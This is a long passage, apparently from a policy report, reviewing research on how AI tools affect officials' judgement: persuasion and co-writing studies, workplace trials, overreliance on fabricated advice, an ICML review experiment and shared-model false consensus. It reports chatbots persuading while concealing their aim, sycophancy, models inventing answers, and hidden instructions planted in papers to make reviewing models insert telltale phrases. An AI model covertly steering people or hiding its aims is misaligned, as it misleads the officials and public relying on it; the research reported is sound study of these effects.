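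A model with a stance may also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with such models shifted people's opinions in different directions depending on the model's stance. The model whose stance was that things had not gone far enough moved people about two and a half times as far as the one whose stance was that things had gone too far. A system prompt that gives an office chatbot the employer's position could have a similar effect, even if the person who wrote it only wanted consistent answers.

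### Suggestions that appear while people write

Writing assistants can influence opinions without any conversation. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

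A larger 2026 study in *Science Advances* used questions closer to policy work, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays in two experiments, some with biased suggestions from an AI assistant. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

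People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about an eighth of the scale's length, a similar share to the 9 or 10 points in many of the chatbot experiments, although the scales aren't strictly comparable. Science News reports that even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

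*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how AI suggestions change writers' views. The suggestions arrive while the writer is deciding what to say, so they draw attention to particular ideas and affect which idea seems natural to pursue next. Writers then adapt the AI's text to their own tone and experience, which makes its framing feel like their own. The study doesn't establish cause and effect, but its account would explain why rejecting a suggestion isn't enough to avoid its influence, since an official who deletes a proposed sentence about costs has still thought about costs.

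### Acceptable and harmful influence

These experiments treat all changes of opinion alike, whether or not the person had a good reason. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a policy costs twice what she thought should reconsider her view of it. Checking accuracy isn't enough to tell good influence from bad, because a chatbot's claims can all be true and still mislead if they include only facts that favour one side.

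*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the influence of AI with that of a deliberative poll, a process most people consider fair. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this kind of poll in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. People who disagree about tax can still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

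Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the policy topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade, and the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the conversations with the change in the original poll.

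Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01), but absent among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects.

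These models changed people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. This seems to conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' result, but that study looked for movement towards a model's political position, while Hewitt and colleagues looked for any change in opinion. People could learn enough from a conversation to revise their views without moving towards the model's politics. The conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study were also longer, at ten minutes on average.

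The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions hardly changed after the AI conversations, whereas it had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the difference, because a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they didn't test this.

The researchers raise several objections to their own standard. Nobody can be completely neutral when selecting the experts and writing the briefing materials for a deliberative poll. The ideal also comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the study excluded immigration. A model might even improve on a poll by providing a relevant fact the participants never heard, but the benchmark would count the resulting difference against it.

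Agreement with a poll is also weak evidence of how the model changed people's minds, because a manipulative argument can push opinion in the same direction as a fair discussion. The association is also an average over many proposals, so a model's effects could match the polls on most issues and depart from them on the one where its developer has a financial interest. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and recommend investigating large departures individually. In practice, policy analysts usually can't make the comparison, because no deliberative poll has covered most of the choices they face, such as whether to weight farms by production.

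A chatbot can still change people's views on policy when they are told its purpose, but by less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy while concealing its aim. It shifted their views by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI made practically no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

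Participants apparently found part of the case convincing even when they knew someone wanted to convince them, and that part of the influence is easier to defend as acceptable. The division is inexact because some people may have discounted sound arguments out of dislike for the campaign's methods. The experiment also can't separate their reaction to the campaign's aim from their reaction to the aim being hidden. And the test works only for intended influence, because when an AI leans one way by accident, there are no instructions behind the lean to disclose.

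### How far the results apply to professionals

Few if any persuasion experiments have tried to change the minds of officials or legislators. The debaters, canvassers and consultants in these studies were there to persuade others, mostly members of the public who had signed up for online surveys. The farm trial comes closest to a test on professionals, but it concerned their choices of method, not their opinions about policy.

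Experts know more than survey participants, which should give them some protection against persuasion by AI. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not the AI's total effect. Aldahoul and colleagues found no reliable difference by political interest or by how many news sources people followed. But people learn much less from following the news than from working on pensions policy for a decade, and neither study can show how that kind of expertise affects persuasion.

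How firmly people hold their views may matter more. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found that people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched. This finding is based on reading the conversations and needs replication. It is consistent with the larger effects the *Science* study found among people who initially disagreed, since someone can disagree mildly and still has further to move than someone who already agrees. An energy official may have firm views on nuclear power but none on how to discount its costs over 60 years. She may be no harder to persuade about discounting than a member of the public, and she would have more use for an answer.

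Unlike survey participants, officials may also have to defend their advice to colleagues, ministers and auditors. That could make them check a chatbot's argument more carefully. It could also make the argument more attractive, because the chatbot supplies the facts and reasons they need to defend a position. These experiments don't test either possibility. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its influence isn't limited to survey answers. But a small donation is a much lighter commitment than signing off advice on a national programme.

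The experiments may understate the effect on professionals in one respect. AISI cautions that its models were most persuasive in long conversations full of information, which people may not choose to have outside a survey. Officials may have such conversations routinely, as the German digital minister says he does. Aldahoul and colleagues say small shifts could add up over repeated conversations, though their experiment covered only one sitting. Regular users also get more chances to notice a slant, if it appears in the same direction often enough to recognise.

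## When relying on AI improves professional work and when experts miss its errors

Following an AI system's advice is a mistake only if the person would have done better alone. Researchers can test this on professional tasks whose answers can be scored.

Suppose an analyst answers 70% of a set of questions correctly by herself, while an AI tool answers 85% correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she always adopts its answer, she replaces a wrong answer with a correct one on 25.5% of the questions (0.30 × 0.85) and a correct answer with a wrong one on 10.5% (0.70 × 0.15), so her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If a colleague who gets 95% right alone does the same, he gains 4.25% and loses 14.25%, so his accuracy falls by 10 points.

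An office's work can therefore improve even when overreliance is common, and a tool that helps most of the staff can worsen the work of the most skilled. The first analyst would reach 95.5% accuracy if she could always tell who was right when she and the tool disagreed, so how much a tool helps depends heavily on whether people can recognise its errors.

### Documents and data at the Central Bank of Ireland

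*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial with 143 of the bank's staff, about 7% of the total. Participants either answered questions about an insurer's published report on its finances or extracted figures from a large insurance dataset, and they mostly chose which task to do. All of them first took a short test without AI. A random draw then decided who could use a web application built on GPT-4o for the task. The markers didn't know who had used it.

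| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Quality, from 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents | Minutes taken | 50 | 33 |
| Data | Score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data | Minutes taken | 32.5 | 33.5 |

AI made answers on the document task 17% better and answers on the data task 12% worse. It also cut the time spent on the document task by a third. The one-minute difference in time on the data task could easily be due to chance.

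Part of the improvement on documents probably came from the way answers were marked. Two of the questions could be read as asking for a yes or no, and 35% and 25% of the answers from the group without AI gave only that, which scored 0 or 1. Fewer than 5% of the AI group's answers were so short, because the application tended to write in more detail. The extra detail would have earned marks even if the application was no better at finding information. The AI group also did well only where the answer was in one section of the report. It did worse on questions that required combining material from the whole document, which is closer to what an official does when writing an overview of the evidence.

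People who had done badly on the first test gained most from AI. From the first test to the main task, scores in the bottom half rose by 0.74 with AI and 0.14 without it, a difference of 0.60. In the top half, scores fell on the slightly harder main task, by 0.39 with AI and 0.67 without it, a difference of 0.28. This fits the arithmetic above, since a weaker reader has more to gain from the same tool.

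The data task attracted people who already worked with data. Those without AI averaged 91%, which left the tool little room to help. Of the 67 people who did this task, 49 had a perfect score on the first test. Among those 49, people without AI averaged 94% on the main task, and people with it averaged 84%. Their skill didn't make up for the tool's weaknesses. But the group without AI worked in Excel with pivot tables, so the AI group may have scored lower because GPT-4o was a worse tool for the job, rather than because they trusted it too much.

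About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and staff timed themselves. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer coding agents can reproduce most published analyses correctly, so the 12% loss on data is best treated as a historical result. An earlier study of management consultants, summarised by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, found the same kind of split. Consultants with AI did more than 40% better at developing product ideas but significantly worse on a business problem that combined figures with customer interviews. The tasks that AI improves or worsens change with each new model, so what a user learned about them last year may now be wrong.

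### Trials in British departments

The British Department for Business and Trade tried its own version of Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) set out the department's plan to evaluate it using a one-week diary and a survey of staff before and after the trial. The department published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial*, in September 2026. HeadTopics reports that Redbox saved time on some tasks, such as creating research, while others, such as analysing data, took longer.

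That resembles the Irish result, but the evidence is much weaker. Surveys and diaries record what people thought of the tool, and access to it was not randomly assigned. Time is also a poor measure of quality.

The department had changed the tool by the time the evaluation appeared. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, explain that staff now choose from a set of purpose-built functions instead of starting with a blank chat. One of these, the Submissions Checker, reviews advice before it goes to ministers. A policy adviser praised it as "an independent pair of eyes" that challenges a document's argument and evidence. One satisfied user doesn't show that submissions have improved, but the design differs usefully from that of the agent in the farm trial. The checker needs a draft to review, whereas the agent usually gave its opinion before the analyst had formed one.

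Trials of Microsoft's Copilot in two departments were larger but had similar weaknesses. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot*, the business department's trial with 1,000 staff found small time savings on most uses, the largest on written tasks, and no evidence of higher productivity. The department's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* relied mainly on a diary that 32% of participants filled in, and it states that its approach had no counterfactual, meaning no measure of what would have happened without the tool.

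The trial at the benefits department involved 3,549 staff in central office roles. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that users saved 19 minutes a day and that 73% of them said the quality of their output had improved. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed non-users for comparison, but the quality figure is still the users' own opinion. The analysts in the farm trial were poor judges of how much an agent had influenced them, and there is no strong reason to think that officials judge Copilot's effect on their work much better.

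Safaei and Longo avoided this problem in *The End of the Policy Analyst?* by asking two panels of retired senior officials to assess finished briefing notes against a set of criteria. People wrote some of the notes, software wrote others, and software with a human editor produced the rest. Only one panel knew that software had written some of them, which helps to separate the quality of a note from the reader's attitude to machines. The notes that software produced alone were not good enough to be useful, but the panels' comments suggested that such notes could supplement an analyst's work.

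Safaei and Longo expected the software to improve within a few years, and it has, so their verdict is weak evidence about current models. Someone should repeat the experiment with these models, though the panels still might not notice if a note left out an option.

### What people do with false advice

In these trials the AI was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it is hard to say whether a user who followed it was careless or sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by making the advice wrong nearly every time. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, were mentioned earlier as a clear case of overreliance.

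The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text about such details exists online, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, made up answers to almost all the questions. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. The model sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

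The next three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the second of these experiments, which had 843 participants. The last column is the remainder after the other two columns.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
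| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The share of correct answers fell from about 28% without AI to 11% with it. Replacing admissions of ignorance with wrong guesses would not have lowered that share, so people must also have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out. Under the payment rule, a participant who declined all six questions would have lost nothing, but the average participant lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

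Only one of the experiments measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and 38 without AI and 74 with it when money was at stake. The higher confidence with AI is odd, because advice that conflicts with people's hunches should make them less sure. It also contrasts with older research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

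Putting money at stake helped a little: participants consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), got more answers right and declined to answer somewhat more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would have less effect on willingness to decline when people had access to AI, but none of the three experiments supported this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their capacity to use it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as in many search engines, and still reduced the share of declined answers from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

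The researchers chose questions that the model would fail, so these results don't estimate how AI affects accuracy in general. When the researchers tried three leading models, the models were often right on all but the hardest question. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good. People also have little reason to check film trivia, whereas an official can look up a figure before sending it to a minister.

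Policy work could still suffer seriously if advisers who use AI stop saying "I don't know", because that is often the right advice. A minister who asks whether a pilot scheme will work nationally may need to hear that there isn't enough evidence to tell. A chatbot can always produce a plausible answer, and an adviser who has read it may no longer feel uncertain.

Accurate advice doesn't automatically help either. In an older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's fact checks of political news headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but these people became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The first analyst in the opening example would have gained 15 points by copying such a tool, so the participants presumably trusted it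 too little or at the wrong times.

### Whether expertise protects

The people guessing at film details had no special knowledge of them. An expert can compare the advice with what she knows, which must make her better at catching some errors. An economist, for example, will notice if a chatbot confuses a budget deficit with a trade deficit.

Requarth (2026) collects evidence against relying on expertise as a safeguard in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*. In one study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was clear, which would be an error of omission of the kind described earlier. Software that misses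 a tumour can also reduce skilled readers' accuracy the most, because they are more likely to have found the tumour without it.

The study had only six readers, and the software was not a language model. If the researchers ranked the readers by the same unaided readings they used for the comparison, part of the decline would have happened anyway, because top-ranked readers have usually had some luck. The study shows how expertise can fail to protect people, but it can't establish how often this happens.

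Requarth also describes German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence. The number they rolled influenced their decision, much as the manipulated asking prices influenced the estate agents. Their legal training evidently didn't protect them from an influence that had nothing to do with law. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to help much either. When people used ChatGPT on questions from the American law school admission test, those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but less accurate in judging it.

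Experience with AI tools may be more useful than knowledge about them. In the Irish data task, AI users who had used such tools more beforehand scored higher. The researchers didn't assign that experience at random, and frequent users may differ in other ways, but someone who has seen a tool fail many times would plausibly know where to look for errors.

How accurate experts are without AI also matters. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find some flaws of this kind. An office that refuses AI help to protect its experts' judgement will still miss the errors its experts already overlook.

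### An experiment with peer reviewers

Kim and colleagues also ran the largest test of AI use among experts doing their normal work, at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where acceptance counts about as much as journal publication. In 2026 the conference received 24,661 papers, and 17,886 reviewers judged them under one of two policies. The strict policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

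The organisers randomised only among authors and reviewers who had accepted either policy. They moved 1,686 papers, a tenth of those whose authors allowed AI, to the strict policy. They also randomly divided 1,920 reviewers between the two policies and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the strict policy and 26.5% of the others. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers were equally confident under both policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. The senior researchers overseeing the process rated these reviews slightly higher in the comparison between papers, but their ratings did not differ in the comparison between reviewers of the same paper.

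This is reassuring about a policy of limited AI use but less informative about AI use itself, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers that made a language model insert two telltale phrases into any review it wrote. This caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers.

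Reviewers were randomly assigned to a strict or a permissive AI policy. Software that detects AI-written text classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35% under the permissive one, so the policy changed the text of only about 13 reviews in 100. The average difference in scores was close to zero (95% interval −0.07 to 0.07 points). If the whole effect came from those 13 reviews, AI could have moved their scores by up to 0.07 ÷ 0.13, or about half a point, without the experiment detecting it. The true limit is probably lower, because the survey suggests that AI use differed much more between the two policies, and reviewers can use AI while reading and then write the review themselves.

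AI can also change individual decisions without changing the average. If AI summaries made reviewers kinder to some papers and harsher to others, the acceptance rate could stay the same while different papers got in. In the farm trial, the average choice would have shown little sign of the agent's influence, because the agent favoured each option about half the time and its effects would largely have cancelled out. To detect this kind of influence at a conference, researchers would have to vary what the AI said about a paper, as well as whether reviewers could use the AI.

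### Recognising a bad answer and noticing a changed question

Two-thirds of the reviewers who used AI said they used it to understand the paper. The permissive policy allowed this use because it left the verdict to the reviewer. But an AI summary could accurately present the same paper as a new algorithm or as a new dataset, and each description invites different criticism.

Requarth distinguishes between rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's sense of the problem has shifted, two abilities that people tend to confuse. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes knowledge of the subject, but that knowledge may not help people observe their own thinking, which they have to do to notice the shift.

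Suppose an official is writing a paper on why school attendance has fallen and asks a chatbot for comments. It replies that her section on fines for parents needs more evidence and suggests a statistic. She knows the subject well enough to see at once that the statistic is wrong, so she finds the correct one and spends the afternoon improving the section. She had wanted to know why children were staying at home, and she accepted no bad advice, but the paper she sends is mostly about fines.

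Most of the trials above could not have detected this. The Irish bank gave its staff a fixed list of questions and marked the answers, and the film experiments used the same method. Deciding what to ask is a large part of policy work, so a tool could raise accuracy on every fixed question and still lead an office to work on less important ones.

A changed question can be a better one. The adviser who praised the Submissions Checker liked that it challenged the draft's argument, and the official may have been wrong to neglect fines. If she compares the two questions and prefers the new one, she has learned something from the chatbot, but switching questions without noticing is a problem.

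Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own fields over time to look for undetected shifts in their thinking. He accepts that scientific training might make people more resistant to such shifts than the participants in existing studies, but he thinks experts who claim to be exceptions should have to prove it. The same applies to policy officials, whose evidence that they are exceptions is currently mostly their own impression.

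### Loss of skill

All of these effects can occur in a single sitting. Over time, people who hand a task to AI also become worse at doing it and at checking the result, because they get less practice.

The loss would be hard to see while the tool is working. In the earlier example, the analyst gets 70% right alone and always follows a tool that gets 85% right. If lack of practice lowered her own accuracy to 60%, her finished work would stay at 85%, but she would be less useful as a check on the tool. She would know the right answer to 60% of the questions it got wrong, down from 70%. Her manager would have no reason to notice until the tool failed or the department lost access to it.

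Kim and colleagues cite some studies suggesting that AI assistance reduces people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, and others suggesting that it can support learning. A distinction from the philosopher Roberto Casati, which Marcoccia and colleagues draw on, may reconcile some of these findings. Casati separates tools that take over a mental task from tools that support a person doing it. A chatbot that writes an official's briefing takes over the drafting. If it comments on a briefing she has already written, she still gets the practice, and perhaps more feedback than a busy manager would have given her.

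Another conference, ICLR, tested the second kind of help in 2025, in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and that judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This shows that AI feedback can improve work whose author had to think first. It doesn't show whether those reviewers also wrote better reviews the next time, without feedback.

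The same gap affects the most encouraging result from Ireland. The staff who gained most from AI had scored lowest on the first test and presumably had the most to learn. They may have learned to read an insurer's report by seeing good answers, or they may have copied the answers and learned nothing. Junior officials are in a similar position, since many learn to weigh evidence by drafting advice and having someone more senior critique it in detail.

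The Irish trial tested people without AI only at the start. An employer could measure loss of skill by testing staff without AI again after a year, and comparing those who had used the tool throughout with similar staff who had not. Skill at working with AI would need its own test, because people may gain that skill while losing others. The comparison would be most reliable if a random draw decided who got the tool first, which a department could arrange at little cost whenever it introduces a tool in stages.

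## What happens when many offices use the same models

Testing staff individually, with and without AI, would not reveal an influence that they all share. If every team in a ministry uses the same model, each team's advice can look reasonable while all of it leans in the same direction. A minister who hears that five teams agree may give that agreement more weight than it deserves.

### Why agreement normally counts as evidence

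Agreement between teams is persuasive because separate teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each of five teams has a 70% chance of finding it, independently of the others. All five get it right 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and all five get it wrong 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so a unanimous answer is about 69 times as likely to be right as wrong. If all five instead copy one model that is right 70% of the time, they always agree, but their answer is only 2.3 times as likely to be right as wrong, the same as the answer of a single team.

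On a judgement call, agreement suggests that competent people who looked at the options separately found the same one more convincing. Suppose two options are so evenly matched that each team is equally likely to choose either. Five independent teams then all agree 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, of the time. Now give all five teams agents with the same lean, and suppose each team follows its agent 86% of the time, as the analysts in the farm trial did. The chance that they all agree becomes:

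0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵ ≈ 0.47

The teams now agree 47% of the time, although they have no more evidence for their conclusions. Ordinary agents may have less influence than those in the trial, so the table also shows the result for weaker influence.

| Chance that each team follows the shared lean | All five agree | At least four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 6% | 38% |
| 65% | 12% | 48% |
| 75% | 24% | 65% |
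| 86% | 47% | 86% |

Strong influence produces this false consensus only if the agents lean the same way. In the farm trial, separate coin flips set each agent's leans, so any five analysts would still have agreed on a given decision only about 6% of the time. If three teams used a model that favoured one option and two used a model that favoured the other, all five would agree 1.4% of the time, and the minister would at least see from their disagreement that there was a choice to make.

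The same problem affects numerical estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two teams' errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, five estimates are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more teams helps very little, because even a hundred estimates would be worth slightly less than two independent ones.

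### Whether the models' advice really converges

The farm trial provides the best evidence of a shared leaning, because the agent made the same choices in 91% of runs when nobody had told it what to favour. OBOZ.UA reports that the researchers worry the effects could reach science and public policy if different teams use models with the same preferences.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) compared people's answers with those of AI agents, each meant to represent one person. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, in both direction and content. Agents most closely matched the people they represented on questions where people mostly agreed anyway, so the description of the individual made less difference. The questions were unfamiliar to the participants, and their own answers might have changed from day to day. The agents also stood in for people rather than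 advising them, so the study is only indirect evidence about policy advice.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how people who get the same answer from an AI system could come to share a belief. A person adopts a belief because of what the system wrote, acts on it, and keeps relying on it later. For example, an official might accept a chatbot's view that voluntary codes rarely work and apply it to her next three briefings without consulting the chatbot again. Since most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, the paper argues that an update to one of these could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Any such shift could be fast, though, because a model update can reach every office in a day, whereas a profession's outlook usually takes years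 to change.

Convergence can also start with the users. Marsh points out that officials in one organisation may share assumptions and phrase their questions alike, so their chatbots return similar answers. A manager can detect this only by comparing the work of several officials.

On the immigration question, however, AI agents' statistical methods varied about as much as those of human teams. Different models may also react differently to the same pressure. When *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* told Claude Code and Codex to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the changes in one agent's methods were uncorrelated with those in the other's (correlation −0.06). An office that runs an analysis with models from two companies might therefore regain some of the independence it loses by using only one.

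The two sets of findings are compatible. Random variation between runs mostly cancels out across many offices, but a tendency the runs share does not. If varied methods lead to similar estimates, the agreement is some evidence for them, because the result doesn't depend on one method. The immigration analysis also involved well over a hundred small choices, so there were many ways for runs to differ. A choice between two obvious options, such as yield per hectare and yield per dollar, allows much less variety. False consensus is probably most likely on prominent choices like this, where the model has a strong default.

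A manager who suspects a shared slant might try to correct for it, but she would need to know its direction. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* warns that the beliefs users expect an agent to hold may differ from the ones it actually holds. If she guesses the direction wrong, her correction will make the slant worse.

### How an option disappears on the way to a minister

Suppose a consultant's report on rural transport sets out five options: subsidised bus routes, on-demand minibuses, council-run services, taxi vouchers, and moving clinics closer to villages so people need to travel less. An official asks an AI tool for a one-page summary. The summary leaves out only the clinics, perhaps because they don't look like transport policy. A senior official has that page summarised again, which removes the taxi vouchers. The minister's briefing then compares only buses and minibuses.

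The minister can still find the council-run services by asking for the senior official's summary, and the senior official can find the vouchers in the one-page version. But neither has a document that mentions the clinics, so that option can be considered again only if someone reads the original report or already knows about the idea.

Officials have always had to leave things out of briefings. The Institute for Government describes the usual safeguard, in which senior officials and ministers ask staff how they reached a conclusion, to check its quality and bring out the trade-offs. This works if the official knows what she rejected and why. An official who read only an AI summary can't explain what the summary left out, because she didn't decide to leave it out.

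The same model could be used at several of these stages. Dunn reports that AI already drafts emails between British officials and summarises ministers' briefings. Using one model throughout wouldn't necessarily lose more options than relying on people. If a report has ten options and three people in turn each drop a random 10% of what they receive, about seven remain (10 × 0.9³ = 7.3). If a model handles all three stages and drops only the same unusual option each time, nine remain.

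The second briefing is more complete, but the briefings of every other department that used the model would omit the same option. When departments' briefings omit different options, a minister from one department can raise in a meeting what another has overlooked, but this can't happen if they all omit the same one. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes because their summaries vary from run to run.

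Ministers can also bypass the chain. The Institute for Government notes that they can now ask a language model about a topic while also commissioning advice from an official. Better-informed ministers should challenge officials more effectively, though the institute worries that they will become attached to superficial talking points. A minister might find the clinics by using a different model or searching for the original report, but if she asked the model that wrote the summary, she could get the same four options and take them as confirmation.

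### Sorting 50,000 consultation responses

Public consultations involve summarising on a much larger scale. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing water regulation in England and Wales, analysed responses with the help of Consult, the British government's tool for this work. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

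*Consult*, a record that the science and technology department (DSIT) published in May 2025, explains the process. The tool ran on GPT-4o at the time. The model classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then extracts topics from batches of responses. It merges the topics into "a much smaller master list", rewords them neutrally, and assigns each response to topics on that list.

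A view can drop out when the model merges the topics. If it is left off the master list, the final stage can only assign responses that express it to other topics or to none. Officials can edit the output, but they can restore a missing topic only if they know it is missing.

Checking doesn't solve this problem. Twenty-two hours spread over 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. A point made in one response in 1,000 would appear in 50 responses, but a random sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of including none of them.

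Samples are better suited to checking whether the tool puts responses under the right themes, and Consult did well on this. The government reports that the tool agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours the tool, because agreeing with at least one of two groups is easier than agreeing with a particular one. A tool that independently agreed with each group 55% of the time would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²).

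The government also gives a fairer comparison, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. In an earlier, less favourable test, Consult chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for two human labellers.

The published summary shows how much detail this kind of analysis removes. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked people what they most wanted from the water system, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained their answer. The summary lists the top five themes, from nationalisation (19% of responses) to regulation and accountability (9%). The five percentages add up to 65%, so at least a third of the responses raised none of these themes. Some of those may have been blank or irrelevant, but readers can't tell from the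 list.

Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent outside the questionnaire, rather than putting them through the tool in this way. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it gave an unusual idea from an organisation a better chance of being noticed than one from a member of the public.

More than 48,000 of the 50,114 responses came through campaigns run by four organisations. In *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Medaglia (2025) warns that AI analysis may give too much weight to people who are comfortable with digital tools. AI also makes it easier to produce responses in bulk. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), researcher Chris Schmitz suggests limiting each citizen to one submission.

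### When consistency is a benefit

A shared tool can also make government fairer by treating similar objections more consistently. DSIT says officials have no standard process for analysing consultations, and its two human labellers chose the same themes only 62% of the time. They also made procedural errors, such as skipping all or part of a response, on 29 of 1,200 responses. How a department records someone's objection may therefore depend on who reads it.

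*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that Britain holds around 500 public consultations a year, at a total cost of about £20 million. If Consult handled them all, a fault in how it merges topics could affect every one. Its engineers could also fix that fault once for everyone, which would be far easier than correcting the habits of hundreds of separate teams.

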